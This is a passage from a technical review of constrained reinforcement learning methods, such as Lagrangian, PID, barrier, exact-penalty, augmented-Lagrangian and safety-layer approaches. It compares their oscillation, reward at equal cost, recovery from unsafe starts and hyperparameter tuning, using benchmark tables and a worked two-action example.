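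The final costs fit this explanation. On Hopper, CSPO had only 13 violations, but its final cost was 7.1, well below the limit of 25. APPO had 129 violations and a final cost of 23.6. The Swimmer row is harder to explain, because the plain method's violation count is only 28 even though its cost averaged 30.5 over the last 100 epochs.

The methods differ less in reward preservation. On most tasks, CSPO, APPO and the plain method all scored within a few percent of 1. The plain method did worse on Hopper (0.82) and Swimmer (0.81), but CSPO's Swimmer score of 0.91 has a spread of 0.99 across seeds. The measure also favors slow recovery, because the policy keeps learning while it recovers. For example, FOCOPS took 24 epochs to recover on Ant and scored 1.03.

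CSPO is designed to correct more gently where cost changes steeply with the policy parameters. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests on three running tasks, recovery on Ant took 5.3 epochs for the steepest 30% of violations and 3.6 for the flattest 30%. The corresponding figures were 6.2 and 2.3 on Humanoid, and 7.5 and 4.2 on HalfCheetah. The slower recovery from steep violations is consistent with the design, but it doesn't show that gentler correction prevented any overshooting, which would take a run with the scaling switched off. Belouadah and colleagues treat APPO as roughly that comparison, but APPO also has a two-sided penalty and a different multiplier update.

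None of the three measures shows how far the cost exceeds the limit. Only the training curves show that, and CSPO's swings look smaller there than those of the other Lagrangian methods. The plain Lagrangian baseline also used a multiplier step size 117 times the policy's, which is the library default that Baelde singled out. When Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's step size, the plain method's stability changed considerably and CSPO's changed little.

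### Results from rival authors

Apart from GUARD, all of these experiments come from people introducing a new method, and their method usually looks the steadiest. They chose the tasks and tuned the baselines, so the rankings deserve little weight. A method's results are more informative when other researchers use it as a baseline, since they have no reason to favor it.

By that standard, the case for damping is fairly strong. An APPO-style penalty reduced the swings in the SAC-ALaM experiments, and in the CSPO experiments APPO recovered faster than the plain Lagrangian method on eight of nine tasks. PID control also reduced the swings in two rivals' experiments, and it shortened violations on seven of the nine CSPO tasks. But in the same rivals' experiments, APPO sometimes oscillated or lost return, which the APPO paper did not report. APPO and PID control probably reduce the swings in cost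 without eliminating them. There is no comparable evidence for barriers or exact penalties, because rivals have reported those methods' final costs and learning curves but not their recovery times.

### What still causes swings

With an exact penalty, the policy can move back and forth across the limit, as it did in the two-action example. That example was a calculation, and none of these experiments isolated the effect in a neural network. The closest result comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that smoothing the penalty made EPO's training steadier.

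Ding and colleagues similarly argue that the max operator in their method, PPO-EAL, could cause oscillation because it is not smooth, and they add the momentum term to counter this. The argument is weaker here because the max is squared, so the penalty's slope approaches zero from both sides of the limit and doesn't jump. The lack of damping below the limit is a better reason to expect oscillation.

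One concern about log barriers is that the gradient becomes very steep near the limit, which Belouadah and colleagues argue but do not measure. IPO's final costs show that the barrier often fails to hold. A steep gradient could be the cause, but so could a policy that starts outside the limit.

In an augmented Lagrangian, a very large σ forces the policy to take very small steps. In APPO, σ also sets how fast the multiplier changes, and Belouadah and colleagues argue that σ can make the multiplier grow aggressively and cause oscillation. Their own results show little sign of this, since APPO's violations were short. Lu and colleagues varied their penalty factor between 0.0001 and 1 and found that performance was generally stable at the smaller values, but they measured only the final policy.

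SAC-ALaM caps σ at 5 to keep gradients from exploding. Each increase raises σ by 1%, but the method's settings allow about 20,000 multiplier updates if the policy updates once per environment step. If 5% of those multiplier updates triggered an increase, σ would grow about 21,000-fold without the cap.

Noise in the cost estimate affects every family. In the two-action example, suppose a PI controller with proportional gain K sets λ from noisy batches of 1,000 actions. For small steps of size h, the variance of p around the limit settles at

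0.00016·h·(1 + K²)/(2K)

where 0.00016 is the variance of a single cost estimate. The leftover swing is smallest at K = 1 and a little over twice as large at K = 0.1 or K = 10. With too little gain, noise keeps setting off new swings that take a long time to die out. With too much, it goes almost straight into λ. At K = 0 the swings have no friction and keep growing until p reaches 0. The best gain still leaves some movement, which only smaller steps or larger batches can reduce.

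Methods that reuse stored experience estimate cost with a learned critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the critic's errors can also make the policy unstable and performance oscillate. To address this, it combines an augmented Lagrangian with a deliberately high estimate of the cost.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, still describe severe swings near the limit as a problem for primal-dual methods. They add that the swings may also come from a source unrelated to the multiplier, because a reward critic trained mostly on unsafe behavior can be unreliable once the policy becomes safe. They also note that a constant error in the cost critic shifts the limit their method enforces. To correct this, they subtract the gap between the critic's average prediction and the average cost in recent episodes, though they acknowledge that the two averages cover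 different states and time spans.

Damping does not correct a consistent error in the cost estimate. If the estimate in the two-action example is always 0.05 too low, the policy settles at p = 0.25 even with a perfectly damped multiplier. There, λ and the cost are steady, but the policy is always over the limit.

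## What do they cost in reward?

The policy with the biased cost estimate settled at p = 0.25 and earned 0.5, a quarter more than the best feasible policy. A table that listed only reward would rank it first, and would rank a policy at p = 0.1, which would earn 0.2, last. Neither is better at the task, since both earn 2 units of reward per unit of cost. Their rewards differ because the first policy exceeds the cost limit and the second uses only half of it.

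### Comparing reward at equal cost

A policy can lose reward by leaving part of its cost budget unused, or by earning less than another policy does at the same cost. A user can often fix the first problem by setting a slightly higher limit, but changing the limit won't help a policy that has learned the task badly.

In the two-action example, the multiplier λ* gives an exact correction. Each unit of cost is worth 2 units of reward, so subtracting 2·(cost − 0.2) from the reward gives 0.4 for both policies. On real tasks nobody knows this rate, and it changes with how much of the cost budget is already used. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the last fifth of a budget of 25 added very little reward on the circle task, while every unit added about the same amount on the button task.

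Comparing reward alone can favor a method that exceeds the cost limit. Ji and colleagues ran the plain Lagrangian method and PID control on 26 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. When a car or a point robot had to circle inside a boundary, PID earned twice the plain method's reward. But PID's cost was 1.8 times the limit with the car and 2.1 times with the point robot, while the plain method met the limit with both.

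Unconstrained reward is also a poor baseline. On the six running tasks, the plain method earned 45% less reward than unconstrained PPO and incurred 98% less constraint cost. The other constrained methods in that benchmark lost between 40% and 55% of the reward, so most of the loss comes from the speed limit rather than the choice of method. The best feasible policy would be the right reference, but nobody knows it for these tasks, so a plain Lagrangian baseline has to serve instead.

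### APPO's eight tasks

Dai and colleagues compare returns only among methods that meet the limit and count every violation as poor performance. Their main table puts four of the five families beside the plain method, on the same eight tasks. It has no safety layer. Each entry here gives the reward, with the cost in parentheses:

| Task (limit) | Plain | PID | IPO | P3O | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
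| Ant Run (103.12) | 997.5 (80.9) | 1,038.6 (100.8) | 1,040.8 (97.6) | 1,054.0 (102.7) | 1,062.9 (102.2) |
| Humanoid Run (20.14) | 4,953.5 (13.7) | 4,989.8 (16.6) | 931.5 (19.7) | 4,864.0 (18.5) | 4,989.2 (18.8) |
| Ball Circle (3) | 727.6 (2.7) | 761.1 (2.6) | 756.7 (3.0) | 610.6 (2.4) | 768.1 (2.3) |
| Car Circle (3) | 1,239.5 (1.8) | 1,204.8 (2.1) | 1,223.2 (3.0) | 1,055.3 (1.6) | 1,262.9 (2.1) |
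| Point Goal (25) | 16.2 (22.2) | 11.3 (24.8) | 19.9 (23.9) | 18.4 (21.8) | 23.6 (24.3) |
| Car Goal (25) | 28.1 (20.2) | 15.5 (24.2) | 25.4 (24.3) | 20.0 (15.3) | 28.1 (18.5) |
| Point Button (25) | 6.6 (17.8) | 2.3 (20.1) | 5.3 (24.3) | 7.0 (24.5) | 8.6 (20.4) |
| Car Button (25) | 1.8 (23.9) | 1.0 (20.7) | 1.9 (60.5) | 1.0 (17.9) | 2.2 (23.9) |

APPO, the augmented-Lagrangian method, earned more reward than the plain Lagrangian method on seven tasks and tied with it on Car Goal. Only its leads on Ant Run, Humanoid Run and Point Goal are larger than the confidence intervals. On Ant Run and Humanoid Run, the plain method left 22% and 32% of its cost budget unused, while APPO left 1% and 7%, so part of APPO's lead on those tasks comes from using more of the budget. All four alternatives incurred about the same cost on Ant Run, and their rewards are within 2.5% of one another. APPO's best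 result is on Point Goal, where it earned 46% more reward than the plain method at a similar cost.

The intervals for cost are much wider than those for reward. APPO's cost is 24.3 ± 19.7 on Point Goal and 23.9 ± 52.3 on Car Button, where the 95% interval runs from about −28 to 76 although cost can't be negative. APPO's interval extends past the limit on all eight tasks, and the plain method's interval stays within it only on the two running tasks. Dai and colleagues count a reward only if the method met the limit, and for most of these entries we can't tell from the data whether it did. Among these five methods, the only clear violation is by IPO on Car Button, where its cost is 60.5 ± 15.3.

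The ranking on the navigation tasks is weak evidence. Dai and colleagues highlight Car Button, where they report that APPO has an average reward gain of 41% over the plain Lagrangian method, PID and FOCOPS. But APPO's lead over the plain Lagrangian method there is 0.4, and both rewards have a margin of error above 2.

P3O, the exact-penalty method, earned clearly less reward than the plain method on both circle tasks and on Humanoid Run, where its cost was also higher. On Ball Circle, APPO earned 26% more than P3O at a slightly lower cost, so unused cost budget doesn't explain P3O's loss there. P3O clearly beat the plain method only on Ant Run, where its cost was 27% higher. Its lead on Point Goal was within the intervals. PID clearly lost to the plain method only on Car Goal, where it earned 45% less at a higher cost.

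### Is the barrier's margin to blame?

In theory, a log barrier loses reward because it keeps the policy away from the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) argues that penalty and barrier methods introduce a bias. Its own method instead reshapes the trust region (the policies close enough to the current one to be allowed as the next) to contain only safe policies, and it argues that an idealized version of this method converges to the best safe policy. Milosevic and colleagues likewise write that an explicit penalty gives policies that are suboptimal for the original problem. This is true of log barriers and quadratic penalties, but not of an exact penalty with a large enough κ.

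But IPO left little or no margin below the cost limit in Dai and colleagues' experiments. On the seven tasks where its average cost met the limit, it used between 95% and 100% of the allowed cost, more than the plain method used on any of them.

On Humanoid, IPO's unused cost budget explains little of its reward shortfall. IPO earned 931.5, which is 4,022 less than the plain method's 4,953.5, and left 0.44 of its budget of 20.14 unused. On the same task, APPO incurred 5.1 more cost than the plain method and earned 35.7 more reward, or about 7 units of reward per unit of cost. At that rate, using the rest of its budget would have earned IPO about 3 more units of reward. The plain method left nearly fifteen times as much budget unused as IPO did.

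IPO therefore lost reward on Humanoid because its optimization failed. The barrier may still have caused this in another way, because its steep gradient near the limit could outweigh the reward's gradient. Dai and colleagues also point out that IPO assumes a feasible policy at the start and at every later step, which they say can't be guaranteed in practice. They don't test either explanation. PCPO, a relative of CPO that has no barrier, collapsed similarly on this task, with a reward of 511.1 at a cost of 20.1.

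IPO did about as well as the plain Lagrangian method on every task except Humanoid Run and Car Button. Among the other tasks, the only difference larger than the intervals was on Ant Run, where IPO's reward was 4% higher and its cost was 21% higher. The original IPO experiments also showed no collapse, though they covered only three tasks.

Zhao and colleagues rank IPO last among the Lagrangian-type methods in GUARD, for both reward and safety. This ranking is weak evidence about barriers in normal use, because GUARD sets the target cost to zero. No policy can have a cost below that target, so the logarithm in IPO's objective is undefined for every policy.

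### Lu and colleagues' running tasks

The final policies in Lu and colleagues' running tasks, where the limit was 25, earned these rewards, again with costs in parentheses:

| Task | Augmented, SPMA | Augmented, PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,202 (22.3) | 3,043 (27.4) | 3,224 (20.0) | 3,011 (13.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,933 (24.3) | 2,934 (17.9) | 3,010 (17.3) | 2,686 (31.2) |
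| Hopper | 1,687 (18.9) | 1,644 (15.1) | 1,675 (18.4) | 1,683 (28.9) |

When both methods used PPO, the plain method got 2% to 6% more reward than the augmented one on every task. Its constraint cost was also lower on Ant and HalfCheetah, so correcting for cost could not reverse the result there. Only the HalfCheetah difference is larger than the confidence intervals. Replacing PPO with SPMA brought the augmented method's reward close to the plain method's, slightly lower on two tasks and slightly higher on Hopper. So the paper's claim of comparable performance is fair.

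Lu and colleagues list the same search options for the PPO version of the augmented method as for PPO-Lagrangian, plus three penalty strengths, so a wider search doesn't explain the plain method's success. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest return among those that met a slightly relaxed limit. This rule can favor a policy slightly over the real limit, such as the augmented method's policy on Ant.

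Running tasks are also poorly suited to comparing methods by reward. Ji and colleagues found that the methods in their benchmark earned nearly the same reward on these tasks but differed much more in navigation. Dai and colleagues' results fit this, since APPO earned under 1% more reward than the plain method on Humanoid Run and 46% more on Point Goal.

### Benchmarks with shared code

Differences between programs can masquerade as differences between methods, so it helps to run every method in one library. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, present such a library, which includes the plain method, PID, IPO and P3O. Dai and Ji worked on both APPO and OmniSafe, but OmniSafe isn't an argument for any one method. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for 14 tasks with a limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. It has none for IPO. These are the PPO versions of the other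 three on the six running tasks and the four easier navigation tasks:

| Task | Plain | PID | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,262 (12.1) | 3,213 (14.3) | 2,637 (20.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,946 (3.4) | 2,838 (8.1) | 2,118 (27.6) |
| Hopper | 962 (14.0) | 1,713 (9.0) | 1,232 (16.3) |
| Humanoid | 6,624 (5.9) | 6,579 (3.8) | 6,342 (126.4) |
| Swimmer | 64.7 (28.0) | 91.1 (19.1) | 38.0 (18.4) |
| Walker | 2,982 (13.5) | 2,183 (14.1) | 2,714 (20.5) |
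| PointGoal | 13.0 (25.8) | 8.4 (25.7) | 1.6 (31.1) |
| PointButton | 4.6 (20.8) | 1.2 (29.4) | −0.3 (52.9) |
| CarGoal | 13.3 (21.7) | 10.6 (30.7) | −1.1 (50.6) |
| CarButton | 0.3 (55.5) | −1.4 (14.6) | −2.1 (43.8) |

P3O earned less reward and incurred a higher cost than the plain method on ten of the 14 tasks, and it did not do better on both measures on any task. OmniSafe's *Case Study* describes P3O more favorably, as earning slightly less than the plain method with smaller swings in cost. But the case study pools all training episodes on four selected tasks, while the table describes trained policies.

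P3O did much better than PPO-Lagrangian in its own paper's experiments, and it earned a reward of 18.4 on Point Goal in Dai and colleagues' table, compared with 1.6 here. The simulators differ, but a gap that large probably comes more from the code or the settings than from exact penalties themselves.

PID got more reward than the plain method, at lower cost, on Hopper and Swimmer. On the other 12 tasks it got less reward, and on seven of those it also had higher cost. The Hopper win is doubtful because the plain method's reward there has a spread of 753 around a mean of 962, so a few failed runs of the plain method may explain the difference.

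The choice of base algorithm can matter more than the rule for updating the multiplier. On PointGoal, replacing PPO with TRPO raised the reward from 13.0 to 18.5 under the plain update and from 8.4 to 19.2 under the PID update, and cost fell in both cases. With TRPO, the PID update earned only 0.7 more reward than the plain update.

Ji and colleagues' 26 tasks allow a cleaner comparison of PID with the plain method. Both met the limit on 12 tasks. Of those 12, each method earned more reward on five, and they tied on two. Over all 26 tasks, the plain method met the limit on 19 and PID on 15.

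Only GUARD makes this comparison for safety layers. USL earned satisfactory reward on every type of task, while the original safety layer did poorly. Lagrangian-type methods gave up a lot of reward on the more complex robots, but they were also safer than USL, and GUARD's results don't allow a comparison at the same level of safety. Both safety layers trained without protection for the first third of the run, which gave them an early advantage in reward.

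### How good is the Lagrangian baseline?

No family consistently earns more reward than a well-run Lagrangian baseline in these experiments. Augmented Lagrangians come closest, since APPO was never behind in Dai and colleagues' table. But that table comes from the paper that introduced APPO, Lu and colleagues only matched the baseline, and an APPO-style penalty often lowered returns in the SAC-ALaM experiments.

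It matters that the baseline is well run, because its results vary so much between implementations. Ji and colleagues compared their version of PPO-Lagrangian with the one in OpenAI's original code, using a limit of 25 for both. On Humanoid, their version earned 72% of unconstrained PPO's reward and OpenAI's earned 7%, and both met the limit. On Ant, the figures were 54% and 31%, so a new method could earn 50% more than OpenAI's version and still earn less than Ji and colleagues' version. But the newer code did worse on PointGoal, where it earned 47% and exceeded the limit by 50%, while OpenAI's version earned 66% and stayed within the limit.

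## Can training start from an unsafe policy?

The rewards and costs above describe trained policies. At the start of training, an agent that picks between the two actions at random has p = 0.5, which is 0.3 over the limit. A log barrier would need the logarithm of −0.3, which is undefined. A program that computes only the logarithm's gradient will run, but it will push p further up. At t = 20, the implied multiplier is 1/(20 × −0.3), or about −0.17, and a negative multiplier rewards cost.

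The exact penalty works from the same starting point. With κ = 5, its slope at p = 0.5 is −3, so p falls immediately. The augmented Lagrangian with σ = 10 has an effective multiplier of 3 while λ is still zero, which gives a slope of −1. But if σ is below about 6.7, the reward outweighs the penalty and p rises until λ has grown, as it does under the plain method.

### How often the policy is outside the limit

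Whether an untrained policy is unsafe depends on the task. A robot that can't run yet will probably stay within a speed limit, but one that moves at random among hazards will touch them. In IPO's Point-Gather task, an untrained policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode, against a limit of 0.1. *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) calls IPO's assumption of a feasible initial policy unrealistic.

A policy that starts safe can later leave the safe set or appear to leave it. In the two-action example, the estimated cost of a safe policy was at or above the limit in about one batch in fifty. C-TRPO, the method in *Embedding Safety into RL*, uses trust regions that contain only safe policies, so an idealized version that starts safe never breaks the limit. But the real algorithm has to estimate costs, and an estimation error can take the policy outside the safe set, where the distance that defines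 the trust region is undefined.

An agent that is updated while in use is a better fit for barriers, because its current policy may already have a record of acceptable cost. That policy also needs some slack, which is the gap between its cost and the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour show that the number of episodes their method needs to estimate the barrier gradient accurately grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack, so starting with half the slack takes 16 times as many episodes per update.

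### Recovery phases

The simplest remedy is to ignore reward until the policy is safe. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) does this whenever no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint. It takes the largest step the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost, then checks the step with a line search.

Suppose p is the sigmoid of one network weight and the trust region allows a KL divergence of about 0.01. Five recovery steps take p from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18. The barrier is now defined because the cost is just below the limit. With batches of 1,000 actions, about one cost estimate in fifteen would still be over the limit and trigger another recovery.

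*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) avoids this by continuing the recovery until cost falls below a second, lower threshold. It also uses a direction that lowers cost without lowering reward, when one exists. *ACPO* (2023), which deals with long-run averages of reward and cost, includes the reward gradient in its recovery step so that the policy loses less reward during recovery. C-TRPO's recovery step only minimizes cost, and according to Belouadah and colleagues it does so within an ordinary trust region.

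A recovery phase offers no guarantee about cost while it runs, and it may never end, because the cost of a neural-network policy can have a local minimum above the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits a high quantile of cost instead of the average, and it has two levels of recovery. If some policies in the trust region meet a limit on average cost, but none of them also keeps an upper bound on the quantile within its limit, the method minimizes that upper bound among them. If no policy in the region meets the limit on the average, it minimizes the average. The paper states that neither these recovery steps nor the normal update guarantees the quantile limit.

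Zhang and colleagues object that recovery requires extra interactions with the environment. P3O needs no separate recovery phase because it uses the same objective whether or not the policy meets the limit. In their Navigation run, which had two limits, the untrained agent broke the hazard limit but not the pillar limit, so only the hazard penalty had to act at first. The agent ended within both limits. This is direct evidence that an exact penalty can start from an unsafe policy, but it comes from one task, and the agent was still breaking the hazard limit while it learned.

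### P2BPO: a penalty that leaks into the safe side

Another remedy is to replace the logarithm with a function that exists on both sides of the limit. P2BPO uses softplus, the smooth version of max(0, x) that also appears in EPO. Let E be the predicted excess cost, as in P3O. The penalty is

(1/β)·log(1 + e^(β·χ·E))

where χ is a penalty factor and β sets how sharply the curve bends. The penalty is almost zero well inside the limit, 0.69/β at the limit and close to χ·E well beyond it.

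Dey and colleagues describe χ as an adaptive penalty factor, but they update it by the plain method's rule for λ, so it rises when cost is over the limit and falls when cost is under it. This makes P2BPO closer to an augmented Lagrangian than to a barrier. In the small-step version of the two-action example, P2BPO settles at p = 0.2, where it earns the full reward the limit allows. χ settles at 4 because the slope of the penalty at the limit is half of χ. The penalty's curvature damps oscillations.

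Because χ starts low, P2BPO doesn't correct an unsafe start immediately. With χ = 1 and β = 10, the total slope at p = 0.5 is about +1, so p rises at first. This is consistent with the paper's training curves, where the method exceeded the limit only in the first few epochs.

P2BPO replaces the barrier's infinite penalty with a finite one, and its theorem doesn't restore the protection this removes. Dey and colleagues prove that, with m constraints, the minimum of their objective is at most m·log(2)/β above that of the constrained problem. But the objective in the theorem leaves out χ, so the slope of the penalty never exceeds 1. In the two-action example, the best policy under that objective is p = 1. The bound still holds because it limits only how far the minimum can be above the constrained minimum, not how far below, so it can't guarantee safety.

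The experiments used three seeds and a cost limit of 25 on every task. The table gives average reward over 128 test episodes, with cost in parentheses:

| Task | Plain | IPO | P3O | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 983 (2.4) | 1,175 (54) | 797 (10) | 992 (4.4) |
| Humanoid Run | 1,496 (0) | 4,210 (0) | 2,562 (0) | 4,632 (0) |
| Ball Circle | 675 (17) | 734 (32) | 575 (22) | 728 (25) |
| Car Circle | 1,223 (22) | 1,276 (41) | 527 (17) | 1,275 (25) |
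| Point Goal | 15 (20) | 22 (37) | 6.2 (28) | 12 (27) |
| Car Goal | 14 (21) | 24 (42) | 10 (19) | 15 (22) |
| Point Button | 4.2 (26) | 12 (77) | 1.1 (17) | 3.8 (24) |
| Car Button | 0.7 (41) | 6.6 (143) | −1.9 (23) | −0.2 (24) |

IPO finished over the limit on seven of the eight tasks and P2BPO on one, so replacing the logarithm with softplus and learning χ together made a large difference to safety. P2BPO's gain over the plain method is less clear. Its largest gain by far was on Humanoid Run, where no method incurred any cost, so the handling of the limit can hardly explain it. On Point Goal, the plain method had more reward and less cost. On Car Button, P2BPO met the limit but its reward was negative.

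### Barriers with a straight extension

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logarithmic barrier for most of the safe side. When the slack falls to 1/τ², where τ corresponds to t, the barrier becomes linear with slope τ and continues past the limit. The method also adds a small reward for exploring near the limit, but only when the policy is moving toward lower cost.

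With the default τ = 20, the switch comes at a slack of 0.0025. In the two-action example, the extended barrier has the same optimum as an ordinary barrier, p = 0.175. At p = 0.5, its total slope is 2 − 20 = −18, which strongly pushes p back down. Outside the limit, the method is an exact penalty with κ = τ, so τ must exceed λ*, just as κ must. With τ = 1, the optimum would be p = 1.

The straight line is finite, so a policy can cross the limit. Yang and colleagues claim that, from any initial policy, their method's total violation is below that of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without bound, but this can't be true in general. If the limit is so loose that no policy can break it, both totals are zero, so neither can be below the other. Their proof compares lower bounds on how much each method improves its own objective, and a higher lower bound does not imply fewer violations.

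In experiments over six seeds, the method had the highest average reward and met the cost limit on all four running tasks and both circle tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, it had a reward of 3,747 and a cost of 432, against a limit of 450. A Lagrangian version of TRPO had a reward of 3,303 and a cost of 515. But Yang and colleagues capped that baseline's multiplier at 2, while the slope of their own barrier can reach 20. If a task needed a multiplier above 2, the baseline could not have met the limit.

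These experiments are also weak evidence about unsafe starts. Four of the six tasks have speed limits, which an untrained robot may well satisfy. The paper says that its update doesn't require a strictly feasible point, but when discussing the running tasks, it calls the initial policy theoretically feasible.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* uses a linear extension too, but inside an actor-critic method that reuses stored experience. It applies the barrier to a critic's estimate of the cost. The extension keeps the gradient from vanishing when the policy is unsafe, so the agent can recover quickly, and the method needs no pretraining. It performed competitively on several control tasks, and the researchers also tried it on a real four-legged robot. If the critic underestimates the cost, however, an unsafe policy can look safe.

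CSPO's time-to-safety measure, applied to the first violation of each run, would show which of these remedies brings an unsafe policy back soonest.

### Pretraining

A developer can also make the policy safe before the main training begins, either by imitating records of safe operation or by training on an easier task first, as Usmanova and colleagues did for LB-SGD. With imitation, small errors can lead the agent into situations that the records don't cover. With either method, a guarantee of safe learning applies only once someone has shown that the pretrained policy is feasible.

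*Recovery RL* (2020) makes exploration safer from the start by pretraining on records that include constraint violations but need not include any successful attempts at the task. One policy pursues reward, and a second tries to steer the agent back to safety when the estimated risk of a future violation is too high. This makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Someone also has to produce the recorded violations, preferably in a simulator or under supervision.

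### When no action is safe

Training with a safety layer can start from an untrained policy, since the layer corrects whatever the policy proposes. But the layer may fail when the agent is in an unsafe state. Suppose a signal is at 0.9, its limit is 0.5 and its sensitivity to the two components of the action is (0.1, 0.2). If each component must lie between −1 and 1, the lowest value the agent can reach in one step is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. No action satisfies the constraint, so the projection has no solution.

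One way out is to let the program exceed the limit at a price. It then minimizes

½·|a − a₀|² + ρ·ξ

where ξ ≥ 0 is the amount by which the predicted signal exceeds the limit. If ρ is large enough, the layer returns (−1, −1), the least unsafe action. This is an exact penalty applied to a single action, and like P3O it always returns an answer without promising a safe one.

The other way is a fallback controller. Krasowski and colleagues describe projections that compute a plan several steps long, ending in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the solver finds no solution at a step, the agent follows the rest of the previous plan until it reaches that set or the solver succeeds again. This requires an earlier plan, so it can't help an agent that starts an episode in a state with no safe plan. Their safety proof therefore assumes that the first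 state is provably safe, meaning that at least one verified action is available there.

### Safety throughout learning requires a safe start

A method can guarantee that every policy in a run is safe only if the first policy is safe. Ni and Kamgarpour assume a known safe start for this reason, noting that safe exploration is otherwise impossible by definition. P3O, augmented Lagrangians and the extended barriers can start from any policy, but they can't provide this guarantee. A safety layer with a verified model needs a safe first state rather than a safe first policy.

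Requiring a safe start is not sufficient, though. IPO requires one and still gives no guarantee, because it lacks LB-SGD's limits on step size.

A developer with a simulator can train with a penalty there until the policy is well inside the limit, then switch to LB-SGD on the real machine. LB-SGD's guarantee then depends on the policy also being safe on the real machine, which can't be established in a simulator.

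## How much tuning does each method need?

Settings that worked in a simulator can fail when training moves to a real machine. The table lists each family's settings and how a bad value shows up in the cost curve. Ji and colleagues describe most of the symptoms for λ and the PID gains, and the values in parentheses for both come from their library. The value for κ comes from P3O, those for σ from SAC-ALaM, and those for the margin from Dalal and colleagues.

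| Family | Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | starting λ (0.001) | cost stays over the limit until λ has grown | cost and reward both start low and rise slowly |
| | step size of λ (0.035) | long periods over the limit, then long ones under it | λ swings fast; cost may look steady, but reward falls |
| PID | K_P (0.1) | cost swings as under the plain method | λ follows the noise, and reward falls |
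| | K_I (0.01) | cost stays on one side of the limit for a long time | cost drops far below the limit after an early violation |
| | K_D (0.01) | cost overshoots when it rises quickly | λ jumps with every noisy estimate, and cost turns jagged |
| Log barrier | t | cost levels off far below the limit | cost crosses the limit, or approaches it very slowly |
| Exact penalty | κ (20) | cost settles above the limit or keeps rising | cost drops sharply after each crossing and averages well below the limit |
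| Augmented Lagrangian | starting σ | cost swings as under the plain method | cost returns to the limit slowly, or jumps if the policy's step is too large |
| | growth factor of σ (1.01) | swings take long to die out | σ soon reaches its cap |
| | cap on σ (5) | swings persist | cost becomes erratic late in training |
| Safety layer | random data for the model | violations wherever the model is wrong | more unsafe actions before training starts |
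| | margin (0.05 to 0.1) | cost spikes when the agent can't stop in time | cost is near zero, but goals near the boundary are out of reach |

The values don't carry over between libraries because the units differ. For example, the CRAX benchmark uses a K_P of 10 but measures cost per step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that is equivalent to 0.01 per unit of total cost, a tenth of the 0.1 that Ji and colleagues use.

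### IPO's search for t

Liu and colleagues argue that IPO's single setting, t, is easier to tune than the two settings of a primal-dual method, the starting multiplier and the step size. On Point-Gather, they compared starting multipliers between 0.01 and 0.1 and step sizes between 0.001 and 0.01 for the primal-dual baseline. Performance was sensitive to the starting multiplier, and the smaller step size slowed learning. IPO's reward and cost both rose with t, so t is too high if a run ends over the cost limit and too low if it ends far below. A binary search can therefore find t, and takes about ten runs to cover the whole numbers up to 1,000. Liu and colleagues usually start from the largest discounted return the task allows, and say they find a good t within a few runs.

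A binary search could work for a fixed penalty or a fixed multiplier as well as for t, because cost generally falls as either one rises. The baseline needed a grid search because it had two settings to choose together, and the values that search found for Point-Circle were still poor.

They also say that t can stay the same when the cost limit changes. In the two-action example, the loss in reward is 1/t at any limit where the barrier can be used. But with t = 20, that loss is an eighth of the available reward at a limit of 0.2 and half of it at a limit of 0.05.

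### Choosing κ requires knowing λ*

An exact penalty works only if κ exceeds λ*. Because λ* is part of the solution to the constrained problem, the user cannot know before training whether a given κ is large enough.

In the two-action example, λ* is 2, so κ = 3 is enough. Above the limit, the objective's slope is 2 − 3 = −1, and the best policy is p = 0.2. Suppose we change the units of reward so that the risky action gives 4 instead of 2, but leave the hazard the same. The best feasible policy is still p = 0.2, but λ* doubles to 4. The slope above the limit becomes 4 − 3 = +1, and the optimum jumps to p = 1, five times the limit.

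The other families respond differently to the same change:

- With a log barrier at t = 20, the policy moves from p = 0.175 to 0.1875. Its margin halves, but it stays within the limit.
- An augmented Lagrangian with σ = 10 and λ starting at zero goes to p = 0.6 in the first round, where it used to go to 0.4. λ then becomes 4, and the second round ends at p = 0.2 as before.
- A safety layer makes the same correction to the same proposal, because its formula doesn't contain the reward.

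λ* also depends on the limit whenever reward has diminishing returns. If the expected reward is 2p − p², λ* is 1 at a limit of 0.5 and 1.8 at a limit of 0.1. A penalty of κ = 1.5 holds the first limit, but at the second the policy settles at p = 0.25. The fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues chose show the same dependence, since on the push task the best one tripled when the limit fell from 25 to 10. And Stooke and colleagues point out that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably within one training run, so a κ that is large enough early on may be too small later.

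Each way around this circularity has a drawback. A user could first train with a learned multiplier to find λ*, but would then already have a solution. A very large κ is safe in theory, but it reduces reward and, as Belouadah and colleagues note, can amplify gradient noise. P3O can raise κ step by step during each update, but this adds a growth factor and a cap to the settings, and the cap must still exceed λ*.

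The right β also depends on the scale of the cost. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of falling into a hole in their grid world, their quadratic penalty needed a larger β to give similar results.

### P3O's answer: normalize the advantages

Before applying the penalty, Zhang and colleagues remove the units from the estimated advantages by shifting and rescaling them in each batch to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

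Suppose the two-action agent has p = 0.5. The risky action has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward and cost of 0. The rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the normalized reward advantages are +1 for the risky action and −1 for the safe one. The normalized cost advantages are the same. Raising the risky action's reward to 4 doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, which leaves the normalized values unchanged. With normalization, any κ above 1 therefore makes the penalty outweigh the reward, whatever the reward's units.

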